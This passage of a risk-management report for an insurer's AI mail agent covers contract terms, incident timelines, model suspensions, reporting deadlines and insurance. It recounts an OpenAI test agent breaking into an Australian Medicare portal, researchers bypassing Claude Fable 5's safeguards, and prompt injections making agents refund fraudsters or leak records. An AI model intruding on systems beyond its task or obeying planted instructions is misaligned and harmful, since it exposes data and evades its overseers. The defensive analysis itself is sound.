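A customer that pays $60,000 a year has little bargaining power, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes some of these clauses compulsory in financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers. The supplier must help with incidents related to its service, free or at a price agreed beforehand. If the service supports a critical or important function, the firm also needs audit rights and a plan for leaving the supplier. An insurer outside the EU can ask for the terms that the provider already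 gives European banks. If the provider refuses, the insurer has to rely more on its own logs and on the daily test emails that reveal unannounced changes.

### The late notice to Services Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing the agent internally with questions about public spending on medicines. The agent read aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Services Australia, which runs the portal, wasn't using the agent, so notice clauses in contracts for its own AI systems would not have applied.

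Emails and messages released by the Australian government show how the time was spent. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and are in eastern Australian time, which puts the break-in early on 19 June.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
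| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September, 6 p.m. | Services Australia takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The usual figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

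A deadline for notice normally starts when the other company knows about the breach. A 24-hour rule would have brought this notice forward by about four weeks, but it would not have shortened the first 54 days. Services Australia could have done that only by detecting the intrusion itself. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the agency might never have discovered it without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

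OpenAI attributed the four weeks between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had since learned to inform people even when its information is incomplete. Waiting has some merit. In NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from the May workshop, the Frontier Model Forum warns against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. But the Forum was discussing reports to authorities, whereas a victim needs early notice to fix the weakness. Sending two notices would allow both early warning and thorough analysis. The first needs to include only the affected system, the time and the suspected weakness, and the second can provide the analysis.

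Services Australia then took more than five days, including a weekend, to find the email, confirm the weakness, agree on what to do and shut the portal. CISA had a similar problem earlier in 2026, when a researcher who had found its cloud keys in a public repository sent nine emails and got no answer. Soon afterwards, CISA and four foreign agencies advised software suppliers to keep security reports apart from customer support, publish a contact in a standard file called security.txt, and reply within two or three business days (Help Net Security, *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance*, 2026).

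The advice also applies to the insurer, because a stranger reporting a breach might well write to the customer mailbox. The mail agent would then process the warning first and could file it as a complaint. The insurer needs a separate address that people check every day, including weekends. Staff should also confirm each notice through a contact they already have, since a fraudster could send a false one to get the agent switched off.

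Victims also cannot rely on the law to ensure they are notified. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reported months before the break-in that Services Australia could not legally compel other organisations to tell it about breaches involving the credentials it issues. The same audit found that the agency took 50 days or more to report 117 of 165 breaches to the privacy regulator. The Australian government is now considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents.

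### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it on 12 June, when the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day.

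The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says its tests showed that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The US Commerce Department dropped the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Customers could not have prevented the suspension through better security, and a contract would have helped little, because a provider has to obey such an order whatever it has promised.

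The controls covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so customers could return to an earlier Claude model or use another company's. Most had used Fable 5 for no more than three days, and they probably still had their earlier arrangements. A company that had spent a year adapting its instructions and tests to one model would have found switching much harder. Buying Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platform offered no protection, since the suspension applied there too.

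If the insurer's agent had depended on Fable 5 and had no substitute, four people would have been answering 280 of the 550 items that arrive each day. The backlog would have reached 5,130 items after 19 days, and they would have needed another 18 days to clear it once the agent was back. The insurer's maximum tolerable downtime for answering complaints is five days.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests, which then go to Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports one benchmark group's unverified claim that the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9. A contract that fixed only the model version would not have covered the new classifier. The insurer should treat a model's return as an update and repeat its tests before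 the agent pays any refunds.

### The cost of a second provider

The cheapest substitute is an older model from the same provider, which the insurer has already tested and knows how to instruct. That would have been enough in June 2026, but it wouldn't help if the provider had an outage, closed the insurer's account or lost the right to serve the insurer's country.

A second provider covers those cases, but it needs its own contract, security review, instructions and injection tests, and it means another company processes customers' letters. Suppose all this costs $30,000 a year. Four temporary workers at $250 a day each would cost $19,000 for a 19-day suspension, or $3,800 a year if one happened every five years. That is much less, but the government issued its order on a Friday, and four people who know the refund rules would be hard to hire by Monday. The five-day limit also applies to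 every interruption, so a low average cost doesn't justify exceeding it.

The substitute may be easier to hijack. If attacks on it succeed 6% of the time instead of 2%, using it for 19 days would raise the insurer's expected loss for the year by about $6,000, from $88,000 to $94,000. That is still within the budget, as long as attackers don't respond to the change by sending more emails.

A sensible compromise is to prepare the second model for a smaller job, such as sorting the mail and drafting replies while staff approve every refund. It would then need fewer permissions and less testing, and four people only checking drafts could handle many more than 280 items a day.

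### Reporting duties after a breach

The insurer may have to report a breach even if its provider caused it. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) warns that whoever developed or deployed an AI system can be liable for an incident in which it acts outside its limits.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that decide how personal data is used | To the regulator, 72 hours after becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely; to the people affected, without undue delay if the risk is high | Since May 2018 |
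| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health care and cloud services | A warning in 24 hours, a notification in 72 hours and a final report a month later | Since October 2024, through national laws, some of which came late |
| DORA | EU financial firms, including most insurers | For major incidents, 4 hours after classifying them and at most 24 hours after becoming aware; an update 72 hours later and a final report within a further month | Since January 2025 |
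| EU AI Act | Deployers and providers of high-risk systems, after serious incidents | Deployers tell the provider and then the authorities immediately; providers normally have up to 15 days | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| US securities rules | Companies listed in the US | Four business days after deciding that an incident is material | Since December 2023 |
| US health privacy rules (HIPAA) | Health insurers and care providers | To the people affected, at most 60 days after discovery | Since 2009 |
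| New York financial rules | Firms licensed by the state's financial regulator, including insurers | 72 hours | Since 2017 |
| US state breach laws | Companies that hold residents' personal data | Varies; 30 days to tell the people affected in New York and California | New York's limit since December 2024, California's since January 2026 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline for reporting breaches to regulators to 96 hours and requiring these reports only for high-risk breaches. A 2022 US law will require critical infrastructure companies to report major incidents to CISA within 72 hours once CISA's implementing rule takes effect. The insurer should check the status of both before it writes deadlines into its playbooks.

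Suppose the insurer operates in the EU, and at 3 p.m. on a Monday its staff discover that a hijacked agent has sent out customers' medical records. If the incident counts as major under DORA, the insurer must send the financial regulator a first report by 3 p.m. on Tuesday, or sooner if staff classify the incident quickly. Under the GDPR, it must notify the data protection authority by 3 p.m. on Thursday. Staff won't have finished reviewing the agent's cases by then, so the first reports will be incomplete, which both laws allow. The AI Act probably wouldn't require another report, even after 2027, because the mail agent is unlikely to be high-risk.

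If the breach happens at the provider, the GDPR requires the provider to tell the insurer without undue delay. European data protection authorities generally treat the insurer as aware of the breach once the provider tells it, so a slow provider wouldn't make the insurer miss its own deadline. But the insurer's customers would go weeks longer without knowing that someone had their records, so the contract should replace "undue delay" with a number of hours.

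A hijack that the payment system stops, and that exposes no data, usually triggers none of these duties, but companies can report such near misses voluntarily. The October 2026 practices include a request for organisations to share theirs with NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA. In TechRadar, the Mitiga co-founder urges deployers to publish theirs too, because developers can see what their agents requested but not what the requests did inside a customer's systems. If enough insurers published near misses, they could replace the guessed attack rate in their loss estimates with a measured one.

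### What insurance can transfer

The insurer can insure its own losses with another company, the underwriter. A cyber policy typically pays for investigators, lawyers, customer notices, data recovery and some lost income, as well as claims by people whose data leaked. Stolen money often falls under a separate crime policy, which commonly covers payments that a fraudster tricks an employee into making, but an underwriter could argue that an AI agent isn't an employee.

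Some underwriters have started to exclude AI-related claims. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US policies, introduced optional general liability clauses that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. In 2025, the underwriter W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policy, which rules out claims based on almost any use of AI. Underwriters have good reason to be nervous, because one new prompt injection could work on every policyholder that uses the same model, whereas burglaries at different companies are mostly unrelated.

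Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla launched a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Neither kind of cover necessarily pays for an attack, because a hijacked agent may still do its normal work as well as before.

The insurer should therefore ask the underwriter for written answers on specific cases. Would the policy pay if a hidden instruction made the agent refund a fraudster, or if the agent emailed one customer's records to another? Would it pay for extra staff if a government order made the provider withdraw the model? Cover for lost income often requires an attack or a technical failure, and the Fable 5 suspension was neither. The insurer must also describe its controls accurately when it applies. In 2022 the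 underwriter Travelers sued to cancel a customer's cyber policy because the customer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to the cancellation.

Suppose the insurer buys a policy that covers every harmful event in its injection estimate. The insurer bears the first $250,000 of each loss, and the policy then pays up to $5 million. The insurer would bear $250,000 of a $500,000 event and $5 million of a $10 million one. Its expected loss from injection would fall from $58,000 to $29,000 a year. If the premium is $45,000, its average yearly cost rises to $74,000, so the policy makes sense only as protection against a loss that would force it to raise new capital. If an AI exclusion applies, the insurer pays the premium and still bears the whole $58,000 expected loss.

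The insurance policy does not reduce the number of harmful events. There is still a 0.4% chance each year that an injection leads to the $10 million leak, and it makes no difference to customers whether the insurer or the deployer pays to notify them. When the deployer checks whether it could survive a large loss, it can deduct any insurance payout it is confident of receiving. But it should count the full loss when it compares the agent's risk with the $100,000 budget, and ignore insurance when it limits how many customers' records the agent may expose. Otherwise, it could buy a larger policy and use it to justify giving the agent access to more records.
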